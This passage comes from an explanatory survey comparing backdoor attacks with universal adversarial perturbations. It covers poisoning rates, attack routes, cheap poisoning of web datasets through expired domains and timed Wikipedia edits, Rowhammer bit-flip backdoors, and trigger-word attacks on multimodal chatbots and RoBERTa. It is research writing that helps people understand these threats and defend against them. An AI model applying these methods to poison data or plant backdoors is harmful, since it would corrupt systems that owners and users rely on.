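| 100 | 0.2% | 93.6% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 96.7% |
| 500 | 1% | 98.4% |

This attack chose which images to poison based on how confidently a model classified them, so the figures may overstate its effectiveness. In the *BackdoorBench* experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%.

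Other recent results also suggest that a poisoning rate around or below 1% is enough. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacks an object detector, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger, and its success levelled off once the rate passed 0.9%. *RPP* (2026) reports over 95% success at 0.3% when some classes have far fewer training images than others. But every attack it tested performed poorly when the trigger also had to be very small, as the trade-off between π and α suggests.

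For very large training sets, the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studied models that learn to match images with captions. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it stayed effective until the set reached a million images and weakened at two million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models.

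### Five ways in, and what an inspector would see

**Mislabeled data.** In attacks like BadNets, the attacker changes both images and labels. An inspector who looks at a poisoned example will see, for instance, a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labeled "speed limit". But if only 0.1% of the images are poisoned, the inspector would have to look through about a thousand to find one. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a variant in which the attacker changes only the labels, so the poisoned examples are ordinary images with wrong labels that could pass for honest mistakes.

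In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the label "cat", so an inspector would see correctly labeled cats wearing hats. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else pushed the network toward predicting "cat".

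This route is harder for the attacker because the network can recognise the cat without using the hat. Goldblum and colleagues describe a solution in which the attacker first alters the images with adversarial perturbations, a technique from inference-time attacks, to make their real content harder to learn. The attacker then adds the trigger.

Clean-label attacks can require poisoning a large share of the target class. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested two of these attacks with 10% of the class poisoned, and they succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time. The researchers had to poison half of the class to make the attacks strong enough to test a defence against.

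**Direct weight edits.** An attacker with access to the finished model can plant a backdoor without changing the training data. One method finds neurons that contribute little to normal accuracy and manually changes their weights to make them respond to the trigger. Goldblum and colleagues describe another, which uses the model to generate artificial images, adds a trigger to them and retrains a few layers. Checking the original dataset won't reveal the backdoor, and there is no obvious way to tell which of the model's millions of weights were changed.

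**Training code.** Altered code can add the second half of the training objective while the program runs, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack. The stored images and labels remain correct, so an inspector would have to read the code to find the extra term. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the order in which the program presents the examples. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Shumailov that did this.

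An attacker who controls training can also adjust the trigger and the weights together. Several attacks in *BackdoorBench* do this, and some produce a slightly different trigger for each image.

**Architecture.** Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the backdoor in the layout of the network. They added a connection that carries the original image straight to a late layer, where a fixed formula detects black and white pixels close together. On most images the formula gives a value near zero, which has almost no effect. On a small checkerboard it gives a very large value, which overwhelms the network's other signals. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the data, labels or training procedure. An inspector would have to notice an unexplained connection in the model's definition, which people often copy from public code without reading it closely. This kind of backdoor does not depend on particular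 weights, which affects how long it lasts.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared three of these routes on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they made 50 models and kept the most effective one that was still at least 75% accurate on clean images, as a real attacker could.

| Route | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Mislabeled data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
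| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing. Editing weights by hand was the weakest method on both measures. The architectural backdoor was as damaging as poisoned data, but it could only cause errors without controlling the predicted label, because its designers could not know in advance which label the extra signal would produce.

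### Choosing a pattern or finding one

In the linear example, the weights determined the UAP attacker's whole pattern, but the backdoor attacker could have used any pixel that is black in clean images, without knowing any of the other weights.

Gu and colleagues make the same point about stop signs. Other researchers had already designed stickers that make a network without a backdoor misread a stop sign, but those stickers had to carry whatever pattern fooled the network. A backdoor attacker can choose something inconspicuous, such as a Post-it note, though the network may not learn a trigger that is too small or too faint. Some attackers give up this choice and use a UAP as the trigger, because the network already responds to it.

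Some ordinary objects act as triggers even though no attacker has planted a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and they cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers makes a network more likely to predict "deer". An attacker who finds such an object doesn't need to touch the training data, but can't choose which label it triggers. By planting a backdoor, an attacker could make the same tennis ball trigger any label in the set.

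## Does every backdoor need both a changed model and a changed input?

With the classic image backdoor, the attacker has to act twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to put the trigger on the input. A UAP attacker acts only at inference, but computing the perturbation requires the model's weights, a similar model or many queries to the model.

The UAP attacker must also get the perturbation onto every input, which a single action can sometimes achieve. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) suggests sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera so that it appears in every picture the robot takes, though the paper describes this idea as mostly conceptual.

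### The case against backdoors

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern has the same effect as an adversarial patch but requires the attacker to modify the model, not just observe it. They call this a "strictly inferior threat model". For example, a dishonest firm that trains a network for a customer could keep a copy of the weights and use them to compute a patch, without tampering with the network.

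The argument assumes that anyone who can plant a backdoor could make a UAP instead. That is true of the dishonest firm, but not of someone who poisons images on the web and never sees the model, or of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own "blind" attacker, who changes only the training code. Either attacker could train a similar model and make a UAP for it, but UAPs do not transfer reliably between models. Conversely, someone who downloads an open model can compute a UAP for it but cannot change the copies that other people run.

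The argument also assumes that the two attacks have the same effect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a backdoor trigger can be much smaller than an adversarial patch. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network with a backdoor triggered by one pixel, and the network classified 99% of images containing that pixel as "hen". Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. The attacker can also choose the trigger freely. In another test, the trigger was a toy Android figure, which they photographed at a zoo.

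So the objection is strongest against an attacker who has the weights, can edit the inputs and doesn't care what the trigger looks like.

### Triggers that nobody has to add

A backdoor attacker can avoid changing the input by choosing a trigger that already occurs in some ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a semantic backdoor. The trigger might be a rare car colour or, as in their experiment, a film director's name in a review. The attacker needs no access at inference, because other people supply the trigger without knowing it.

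The trigger has to be rare, or an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the errors it causes. If a tenth of all cars were the trigger colour, for example, the model could get up to a tenth of cars wrong by giving the attacker's label instead of the correct one. The attacker also gives up control over when the backdoor activates and on whose input.

### Poisoning aimed at one image

Some training-time attacks have no trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) considers attackers who cannot change the input at inference. For instance, a retailer might want a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. An attacker has the same problem with face recognition at a staffed security desk. Adversarial examples and backdoors that need an added trigger don't work in these situations.

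Their attacker picks a target image t, such as a particular photograph of a fish, and a base image b from another class, such as a dog. Write f(x) for the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises the image x. The attacker then looks for the poison image p, which is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term makes the network's summary of the poison match its summary of the fish. The second keeps the poison looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A person labeling the training data sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". When the network trains on that example, its decision boundary moves so that the poison falls on the "dog" side. The fish has almost the same summary, so it ends up on that side too. The poison is a kind of adversarial example, because a clean network would classify this dog as a fish.

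Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a pre-trained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. In 1,099 runs, each with a different target, a single poison image worked every time, and average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But the setup favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 inputs and only about 1,800 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

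The attack was harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. A single poison image failed because the early layers adjusted until the network again represented it like an ordinary member of its class. They then used 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. This made the network classify the target, a bird, as a dog about 60% of the time.

Even then, the network started from pre-trained weights, and the attacker knew the model. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, later made poison images that also work on models the attacker has not seen, and *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated an attack on networks trained from scratch.

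These attacks count as targeted poisoning, not as backdoors. Cinà and colleagues point out that without a trigger, the attacker has to know in advance which input should fail, and that the attack isn't expected to work on any other input.

### What it costs to poison web data

Every data poisoning attack depends on getting the poisoned data into someone's training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies how hard this is. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the images again. Some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose the images that later users download from it, but can't change the captions.

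At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the 408 million captioned images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the share would have been at least 0.05%.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets to count the downloads, but served no poisoned images. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

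They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match images with captions. The model gave one chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of trials. A similar attack to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger, so these results do not show how much poisoning a backdoor requires.

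Text datasets can be vulnerable as well. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets come from snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Each snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before the article is copied. The edit would stay in the snapshot even after editors had removed it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to include checks that detect changed files, but three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include them.

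Money is therefore a minor obstacle. Timing is a bigger one, because the attacker has to act before the victim downloads the data and may never learn who trained on it. A UAP attacker can wait until a model is in use before deciding whether to attack it.

### Changing the weights while the model runs

An attacker can also plant a backdoor after a model is deployed. A technique called Rowhammer exploits a weakness in memory chips, where repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in the rows next to it. A program running on the same machine as the model can use Rowhammer to change the model's weights, even without permission to edit them.

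Planting a backdoor may take very few bit flips. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number fell over successive attacks. TBT and ProFlip, two early attacks, needed 84 and 12 flips respectively to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier. OneFlip, published in 2025, needs only one flip.

These counts assume the attacker can flip any bit. In practice, only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, their positions differ from chip to chip, and the technique also flips bits the attacker did not want to change. Roy and colleagues first map a chip's weak cells and then design the backdoor around them. On three chips, their attack success rate was close to 90%, with clean accuracy above 83%. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to computers whose main processor and graphics unit share memory, with an average success rate of 88.9% and clean accuracy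 of 86.3%.

Roy and colleagues call this an inference-time backdoor because the weights change after deployment. It still needs both a changed model and a changed input, so only the timing is unusual. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's machine, know the model and study the memory chip beforehand. In *BridgeHammer*, the attacker must also be able to pause the victim's program. However, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) considers attacks of this kind by attackers who do not have the weights.

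Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's objection applies fully here. An attacker who knows the weights and can edit the inputs could compute a UAP without changing the memory, so flipping bits is worthwhile only if it gives a better trigger or a higher success rate. The objection does not apply when the input stays unchanged. Wu and colleagues' definition of weight attacks includes this case, in which the attacker makes a model misclassify chosen clean inputs.

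### "Backdoors" in an untouched model

Lu and colleagues use the term "test-time backdoor" for an attack that never changes the model. Their method, AnyDoor, targets chatbots that accept an image together with a question. The attacker adds a universal perturbation to the image and later puts a trigger word in the question. Write M for the chatbot, V for the image, Q for the question, A(V) for the perturbed image and T(Q) for the question with the trigger. The attacker wants

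M( A(V), Q ) = M( V, Q ) and M( A(V), T(Q) ) = the attacker's chosen answer.

The perturbation should have no effect until the trigger word appears. Lu and colleagues trained it much like an ordinary UAP, using the chatbot's gradients, but included both conditions in the loss.

They tested it mainly on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. The perturbation was a noisy border six pixels wide, made from only 40 image-question pairs. With the trigger word "SUDO", the chatbot returned exactly the attacker's sentence 89.5% of the time on one set of questions and about 95% of the time on two others. A faint pattern over the whole image, with a budget of 32 out of 255, succeeded 52.5% to 72.5% of the time.

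The perturbation was less successful at leaving the chatbot's answers unchanged when the trigger was absent. Lu and colleagues compared answers with and without the border using BLEU, which measures shared phrases and gives identical texts a score of 100. The scores were only 41 to 47, so the border clearly changed the wording, though many of the answers may still have been correct.

AnyDoor resembles a backdoor because the attacker can set it up at one time and activate it at another, which Lu and colleagues consider the main difference between backdoors and ordinary adversarial attacks. The attacker can also switch to a new trigger word by computing a new perturbation. But removing the perturbation from the image restores the chatbot's normal behaviour. Under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition, which requires a changed model, AnyDoor is a universal adversarial perturbation that works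 only with a particular word.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the term "backdoor" even more broadly. Their tool, BADAAS, makes a classifier do a job it was not built for by applying a fixed mask to every input and giving the classifier's labels new meanings. In one test, they gave handwritten letters to a network trained on digits and took "4" to mean A and "8" to mean B. With the best mask, this method correctly identified 96% of 2,000 letters.

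They also sorted photographs of faces using a classifier that detects sexual or violent images. It distinguished black from white people with 73% to 86% accuracy in three runs, but its accuracy was only 64% to 66% for sex and for whether a person was over 25. Guessing would give 50%.

Cerreta and Costa say that BADAAS activates biases that the model already has. The letter results have a simpler explanation, because an A looks rather like a 4 and a B like an 8. The face results are better evidence, because the best mask paired white faces with the "unsafe" label in all 12 runs of the race task. Cerreta and Costa treat this as a reason to investigate the training data, not as proof that it is biased.

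BADAAS finds its masks by trial and error, which took about five hours and up to 26 million queries for each mask of faces. A service that limited queries would make the attack much harder to carry out.

Cerreta and Costa's claim that the attack is fully black-box is doubtful. The search relies on maps of which pixels most affect the classifier's output, and the method they cite for making these maps uses gradients. An attacker would need the classifier's weights, or at least a similar model, to compute gradients.

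BADAAS also has different victims from most backdoors. The attacker supplies the images and wants the new answers, so nobody receives a wrong prediction unknowingly. The victims are the classifier's owner, whose system performs the attacker's task, and the people in the photographs.

### The four combinations

A backdoor can work without a changed input if its trigger occurs naturally. Whether it can work without a changed model depends on the definition, since AnyDoor and BADAAS count as backdoors only if the definition doesn't require planting them in the weights. If neither the model nor the input changes, the attacker can only look for mistakes the model already makes. Such mistakes can be common, as in the one-pixel experiment, where the ImageNet network got about 31% of clean images wrong.

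| | Input unchanged | Input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | An ordinary mistake that the attacker finds | A UAP; AnyDoor; BADAAS |
| Model changed | A backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger; poisoning aimed at one image | BadNets; a backdoor planted by flipping bits in memory |

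## How precisely can each attack control the output?

Wu and Zhang rate the control that a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) gives as coarse, with random errors, and that of a targeted backdoor as fine-grained, but they ran no experiments with UAPs. "Control" can mean at least four things: which inputs the attack affects, which output it produces, how complicated the new behaviour can be, and how freely the attacker can choose the pattern. UAPs do much better on some of these than on others.

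### Choosing the label

Even an untargeted UAP causes errors that follow a pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who discovered the dominant labels, drew a graph of GoogLeNet's mistakes, with an arrow from label i to label j if the UAP made the network label most images of class i as j. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most of the arrows pointed to a single label. An attacker who tries the UAP on sample images can therefore learn roughly which label each class will receive, but cannot choose that label.

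To choose the label, the attacker changes the loss used to train the perturbation. Write zᵢ for the score that the network gives label i once the perturbation is on the image, and t for the label the attacker wants. In their 2020 paper on images and perturbations, Zhang and colleagues minimised the average over many images of

max( (highest zᵢ among the other labels) − zₜ, −κ ).

This loss falls as the target's score rises relative to the others, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. This cap keeps images that already get the target label from dominating the average, so training concentrates on the rest.

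With "sea lion" as the target and a perturbation limit of 10 out of 255, the UAP made VGG-16 label 83% of images "sea lion". It changed the label of about 93% of images, so roughly one in ten got some other wrong label. Across eight target labels, the average success rate on VGG-16 was about 74%, so "sea lion" was an easier target than average. On AlexNet, the average was only about 45%.

*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) adapts the original 2016 algorithm instead. The adapted algorithm pushes one image at a time toward the target label and keeps each step only if the image then gets that label. Hirano and Takemoto capped the 2-norm of the perturbation at 6% or 8% of the norm of an average ImageNet image. The table gives the percentage of new images that received the target label.

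| Target label | VGG-16, 6% | VGG-16, 8% | ResNet-50, 6% | ResNet-50, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 89.8 |
| Broccoli | 29.0 | 59.5 | 46.6 | 73.9 |
| Stone wall | 46.7 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 91.3 |

Random perturbations of the same size produced the target label less than 1% of the time. An attacker using a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) can choose the label, but some labels are much harder to reach than others, and the perturbation rarely produces the chosen label on a network with a different architecture.

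A backdoor attacker has less need to choose a label that is easy to produce, because training teaches the model to output the chosen label when it sees the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked the label "hen" at random for their one-pixel trigger, and the trigger worked 99% of the time. BadNets was just as reliable for every pair of a digit and a wrong label.

### Choosing which images go wrong

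Neither attack affects images without the pattern. But the attacker cannot always choose which images contain it. A sticker on a camera lens, for example, adds the same pattern to every image the camera takes. If the network then gets almost all of them wrong, somebody will probably notice.

In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tried to make UAPs that cause errors only on chosen classes. They first trained a perturbation only on images from five chosen classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five classes, but also by 54 points on the other 95. They then added a second loss term that rewards correct predictions on the other classes, and drew half of each training batch from them. The resulting perturbation was more selective but weaker, reducing accuracy by 49 points on the chosen classes and 17 points on the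 others.

The ImageNet tests used a budget of 15 out of 255 and targeted five groups of three classes on each of four networks. The best result was for aircraft on ResNet-152, where accuracy fell by 79 points on the aircraft and 16 on everything else. The worst was for space objects on VGG-16, where the attack was hardly selective: accuracy fell by 20 points on the space objects and 18.5 on everything else. Across all 20 tests, the classes the attack was meant to spare lost between 13 and 20 points.

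In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attempted the harder task of moving one chosen class to one chosen label while leaving the other classes alone. They tried ten random pairs on ImageNet, such as "photocopier" to "castle", again with a budget of 15. Averaged over four networks, about 75% of images from the chosen class received the chosen label, as did about 16% of images from other classes. The 16% excludes images from other classes that changed to a different wrong label, so the side effects may have been larger.

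The attacker can adjust this balance. The loss is the sum of a term for the chosen class and α times a term for the other classes. Benz and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments, but also varied it in a test on ResNet-50:

| α | Chosen class moved to the chosen label | Other classes moved to the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 94.0% | 21.4% |
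| 2 | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In this test, raising α from 1 to 2 cut the side effects by more than half and lowered the success rate by only four points, so a UAP can probably be more selective than the main results suggest. However, setting α too high made the perturbation useless.

Selectivity was easiest to achieve on German traffic signs. In one test, which paired the sign for the end of earlier restrictions with the sign for the end of a no-overtaking zone, the perturbation moved every image of the chosen sign and less than 2% of the others. Benz and colleagues suspect this is because images of the same sign vary so little. Patches were much less selective. Three patches made for VGG-16 moved 80% to 96% of images in the chosen class, but also 42% to 45% of all other images. Moving three classes to one label at once also increased the side effects, and moving several classes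 to different labels had only limited success.

The backdoors in BadNets also linked one digit to one wrong label, and on simple images like these both attacks can be nearly perfect. None of the ImageNet backdoors discussed here was designed to change the label of one class while leaving the others unchanged, so the UAP results in this harder setting have no direct backdoor counterpart.

Content already in an input can trigger a backdoor, without any added pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a backdoor triggered by the name of the director Ed Wood. During training, their code replaced random parts of reviews with the name and labeled the results positive. The backdoored model labeled 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 53% for a normal model. Accuracy on the ordinary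 test set was 91.3%, compared with 91.4% without the backdoor.

Few of the real reviews in the test set mention Wood, so the 98% probably comes mostly from reviews with the name inserted. But the backdoor also worked on some unaltered reviews. The model labeled one positive even though the reviewer called the film awful and added that "even ed wood could have done a better job".

### Making the model do something else

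Most backdoors and targeted UAPs make the model output the same wrong label every time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also planted backdoors whose output depends on what is in the image.

In one experiment, a network trained to read two-digit numbers, each made of two handwritten digits side by side, contained two backdoors. One trigger in the corner of the image made it add the digits and another made it multiply them, so it would read 73 as 10 or as 21. In a system that reads cheques, this would change the amount. The network added correctly 95.2% of the time and multiplied correctly 95.5% of the time, and it read ordinary numbers slightly better than a normal network did (96.0% against 95.8%). A normal network scores about 10% on the addition test because some numbers, such as 07, equal the sum of their digits.

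The network has to learn these extra tasks without getting worse at its main one, and the attacker, who changes only the training code, cannot adjust anything once training starts. The code therefore sets the balance itself. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the main task and on the backdoor task, it looks for weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to 1, with neither below zero, and minimise

‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖².

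This tends to give the larger gradient the smaller weight, so that neither task dominates training. The gain was modest, since the network with fixed weights already read 94.5% of ordinary numbers correctly and did the arithmetic correctly 93% to 94% of the time.

Another backdoor turned a network that counts faces into one that recognises people. The normal labels were "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5 or more". When one pixel was off, four of these labels each stood for a chosen person, and the fifth meant that none of the four was in the photograph. The backdoored network identified the four people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for a normal network, while its accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. An attacker who could see only published attendance counts could use them to find out whether a particular person was there. At 62% accuracy the answer would often be wrong, though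 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider the figure high for a small network not designed to recognise faces.

They say that UAPs cannot produce complex behaviour like this. They mention adversarial reprogramming, in which an altered input makes an unmodified model perform a different task, and cite *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* by Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein. But they object that the perturbation covers almost 90% of the image.

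That is a good objection for an attacker who wants to hide the pattern, but a fixed pattern can still change the task. BADAAS used a single mask to make a digit classifier identify letters, and AnyDoor's border made an unmodified chatbot return a whole sentence chosen by the attacker.

But BADAAS could rely on distinctions that the digit classifier already made. A network doesn't need to learn how to multiply two digits in order to read numbers, but the backdoor attacker can add that ability during training.

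### Spreading errors over several labels

Wu and Zhang designed CUBA to spread its errors across multiple labels because many defences look for a trigger that always leads to the same label. The attacker can include all the wrong labels or a smaller set.

Spreading a backdoor's errors across different wrong labels is hard. An earlier untargeted backdoor attack trained the network only to avoid the correct label on images with the trigger. When Wu and Zhang tested it on 1,000 images of one class, the network gave 890 of them the same wrong label.

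Wu and Zhang blame overconfidence. The usual loss keeps falling as the network raises one score higher and higher, so the network becomes almost certain of a single wrong label. They made two changes to prevent this. First, they divide the list of scores by its length, which limits how confident the network can become. Second, for an image with the trigger and correct label y, they minimise

−Σ log pₜ, summed over every label t except y,

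where pₜ is the probability that the network gives label t. If any of these probabilities is close to zero, its logarithm makes the loss very large, so the loss is lowest when all the wrong labels are equally likely. To confine the errors to a chosen set, the attacker sums over that set only.

They measured how evenly the errors spread with a "dispersibility score". If there are H possible labels and pⱼ is now the share of successful attacks that produced label j, the score is

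1 − √( (1/H) Σ (pⱼ − 1/H)² ).

The score is 100% when errors are spread evenly across the labels. If every error goes to one label, the score is still 1 − √(H − 1)/H, which is 70% with ten labels and 90% with a hundred. The fourth column of the table gives this minimum because the scores look more impressive without it.

| Dataset and labels used | Attack success rate | Dispersibility | Lowest possible score | Clean accuracy (normal network) |
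|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 99.8% | 92.7% | 70% | 93.5% (93.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, five | 99.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 93.7% (93.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, two | 99.7% | 98.4% | 50% | 93.9% (93.9%) |
| CIFAR-100, all | 98.8% | 97.1% | 90% | 74.6% (75.0%) |

With two labels, a score of 98.4% means a nearly even split of about 52 to 48. With all ten CIFAR-10 labels, the typical label's share was about seven percentage points from an even 10%. CUBA therefore controls the spread well over a small set of labels but only roughly over a large one.

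In the rows that use all the labels, any wrong label counts as a success, so their results are comparable to the fooling ratio of an untargeted UAP, not the success rate of a targeted one.

CUBA also differs from a UAP, which is one fixed pattern, by using a separate faint trigger for each image. A second network, trained together with the classifier, generates these triggers, so the attacker needs that network to carry out the attack.

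Targeted UAPs already send most images to one chosen label, the narrowest range possible, although Wu and Zhang write that a UAP could not keep its errors within a chosen range. Spreading a UAP's errors evenly over two or five labels would be a different problem, and none of the experiments described here tried it.

### A backdoor for every label

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker has to choose the target label before training. Someone who poisons a public dataset may not yet know which label will be useful. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports that planting a separate backdoor for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels would mean poisoning more than 10% of the dataset.

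They needed far fewer poisoned images because they gave similar classes similar triggers. They used a public network to summarise each class with 30 numbers, then replaced each number with a one if it was above the average across classes and a zero if it was below. They drew the resulting code as a grid of black and white squares covering 3.8% of the image. Two kinds of dog might share most of their squares, so poisoned images for one also help the network learn the trigger for the other. After training, the attacker can choose any label and add its grid to an image.

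Schneider and colleagues compared this with giving each class an unrelated random pattern. The success rates are averages over all 1,000 labels.

| Poisoned images | Share of the dataset | Related codes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

Two poisoned images per class were enough for related codes to work most of the time. With eight per class, random patterns did better, because the related codes, each 30 ones and zeros long, did not distinguish every class from every other. With 12,000 poisoned images, the method's success rate fell from 99.7% on 2,000 classes to 91.8% on 4,000 and 47.3% on 6,000.

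The grid is easy to see, so Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, replaced it with a faint pattern over the whole image. They trained a network to draw one pattern per label, connecting similar classes so that their patterns would support each other. The average success rate over the 1,000 labels was 72.0% with 0.16% of the dataset poisoned and 94.4% with 0.86% poisoned. Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%. The attack depended on the connections between classes, which raised the success rate from 15% to 91% in one test. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes to connect, the attack succeeded 23% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate.

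Control also varied by label. In Lin and colleagues' breakdown, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time for 643 labels, but less than 50% of the time for 45. So a backdoor that has to be able to produce every label has some of the same weakness as a targeted UAP.

Like a backdoor attacker, a UAP attacker with the network's weights can reach every label, by computing a new perturbation for each one. The advantage of an all-class backdoor is that the attacker can reach any label without the victim's weights.

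### How free is the choice of pattern?

A UAP attacker has to use whatever pattern the optimisation program finds. Hirano and Takemoto found that their UAPs partly resembled the target object and left visible traces on whitish photographs.

The backdoor attacker has a wider but still limited choice of trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that white pixels would make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic. Schneider and colleagues drew their codes either as a grid in the corner or as coloured blocks blended faintly over the whole image. With 2,000 poisoned images, the grid succeeded 80.1% of the time and the blended version 0.4%. With 8,000, the blended version succeeded 92.9% of the time.

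The most ambitious backdoors lose much of this freedom. In both CUBA and IU, a network generates the triggers. Lin and colleagues trained their network against a clean, publicly available classifier, so that adding a pattern would already push that classifier toward the target label. Their triggers are therefore very similar to targeted UAPs, and some of their success may not come from the poisoning.

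### Success rates at the same size

IU and the UAPs of Hirano and Takemoto can be roughly compared because both change the whole image and target chosen ImageNet labels. The two papers measure the size of the change differently, but both measures convert to r, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value on a 0 to 255 scale.

Lin and colleagues use the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which equals 20 log₁₀(255/r) decibels, where r is the root-mean-square change to the pixel values. Their standard setting of 30 decibels gives an r of about 8. Hirano and Takemoto limit the 2-norm of the change to 3,000 or 4,000. A 224 × 224 image in three colours has 150,528 values, so r is at most 3,000/√150,528, or about 7.7, under the smaller limit and about 10.3 under the larger one.

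| Typical change to a pixel value | Targeted UAP on ResNet-50 | IU backdoor on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 | Not tested | 82.0% |
| About 8 | 62.5% | 91.3% |
| About 10 | 85.0% | 92.0% |

The UAP figures are averages over golf ball, broccoli and stone wall. The backdoor figures are averages over all 1,000 labels, with 0.62% of the dataset poisoned. The networks also differ, but this probably does not explain the gap, because IU did slightly better on ResNet-50 (93.8% with the same share poisoned) than on ResNet-18.

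The backdoor is much more effective when the pattern is faint, but a slightly stronger UAP makes up most of the difference. Three labels are too few for a firm conclusion. Hirano and Takemoto's algorithm is also simple, so a better one might achieve more with the same budget.

The backdoor's advantage is much clearer for very small patterns. None of the UAPs or adversarial patches described here comes close to controlling an ImageNet network with one pixel.

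None of these papers tested both attacks on the same network with the same target labels and size limit. Testing the IU triggers on both a clean network and a backdoored one would show how much of the control comes from the poisoning.

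## What survives when an image classifier is fine-tuned, retrained or replaced?

Wu and Zhang call a backdoor permanent because the model's weights store it, and a UAP temporary. But weights change. A company that downloads an image classifier will often fine-tune it, and may later train a replacement. Persistence is how much of an attack's effect remains after a change like this, so a claim about persistence has to name the change:

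- **Clean fine-tuning:** further training on images that nobody has tampered with.
- **Fine-tuning on attacked inputs:** further training on images that carry the perturbation or trigger, with correct labels.
- **Retraining on the same data:** starting again from fresh random weights, with any poisoned images still in the training set.
- **Retraining on clean data:** starting again without them.
- **A new architecture:** replacing the network with one of a different design.

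A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) persists only if the old perturbation still works on the changed model. An attacker who computes a new one for that model is repeating the attack.

### Retraining the linear classifier

The backdoored linear classifier has 10,000 ordinary weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a weight of −20 on a corner pixel. That pixel is 0 in every clean image, so fine-tuning on clean images never changes its weight.

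Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose each step removes 0.000005 of the weight's current value. After 100,000 steps, the corner weight is

−20 × 0.999995^100,000 ≈ −12.

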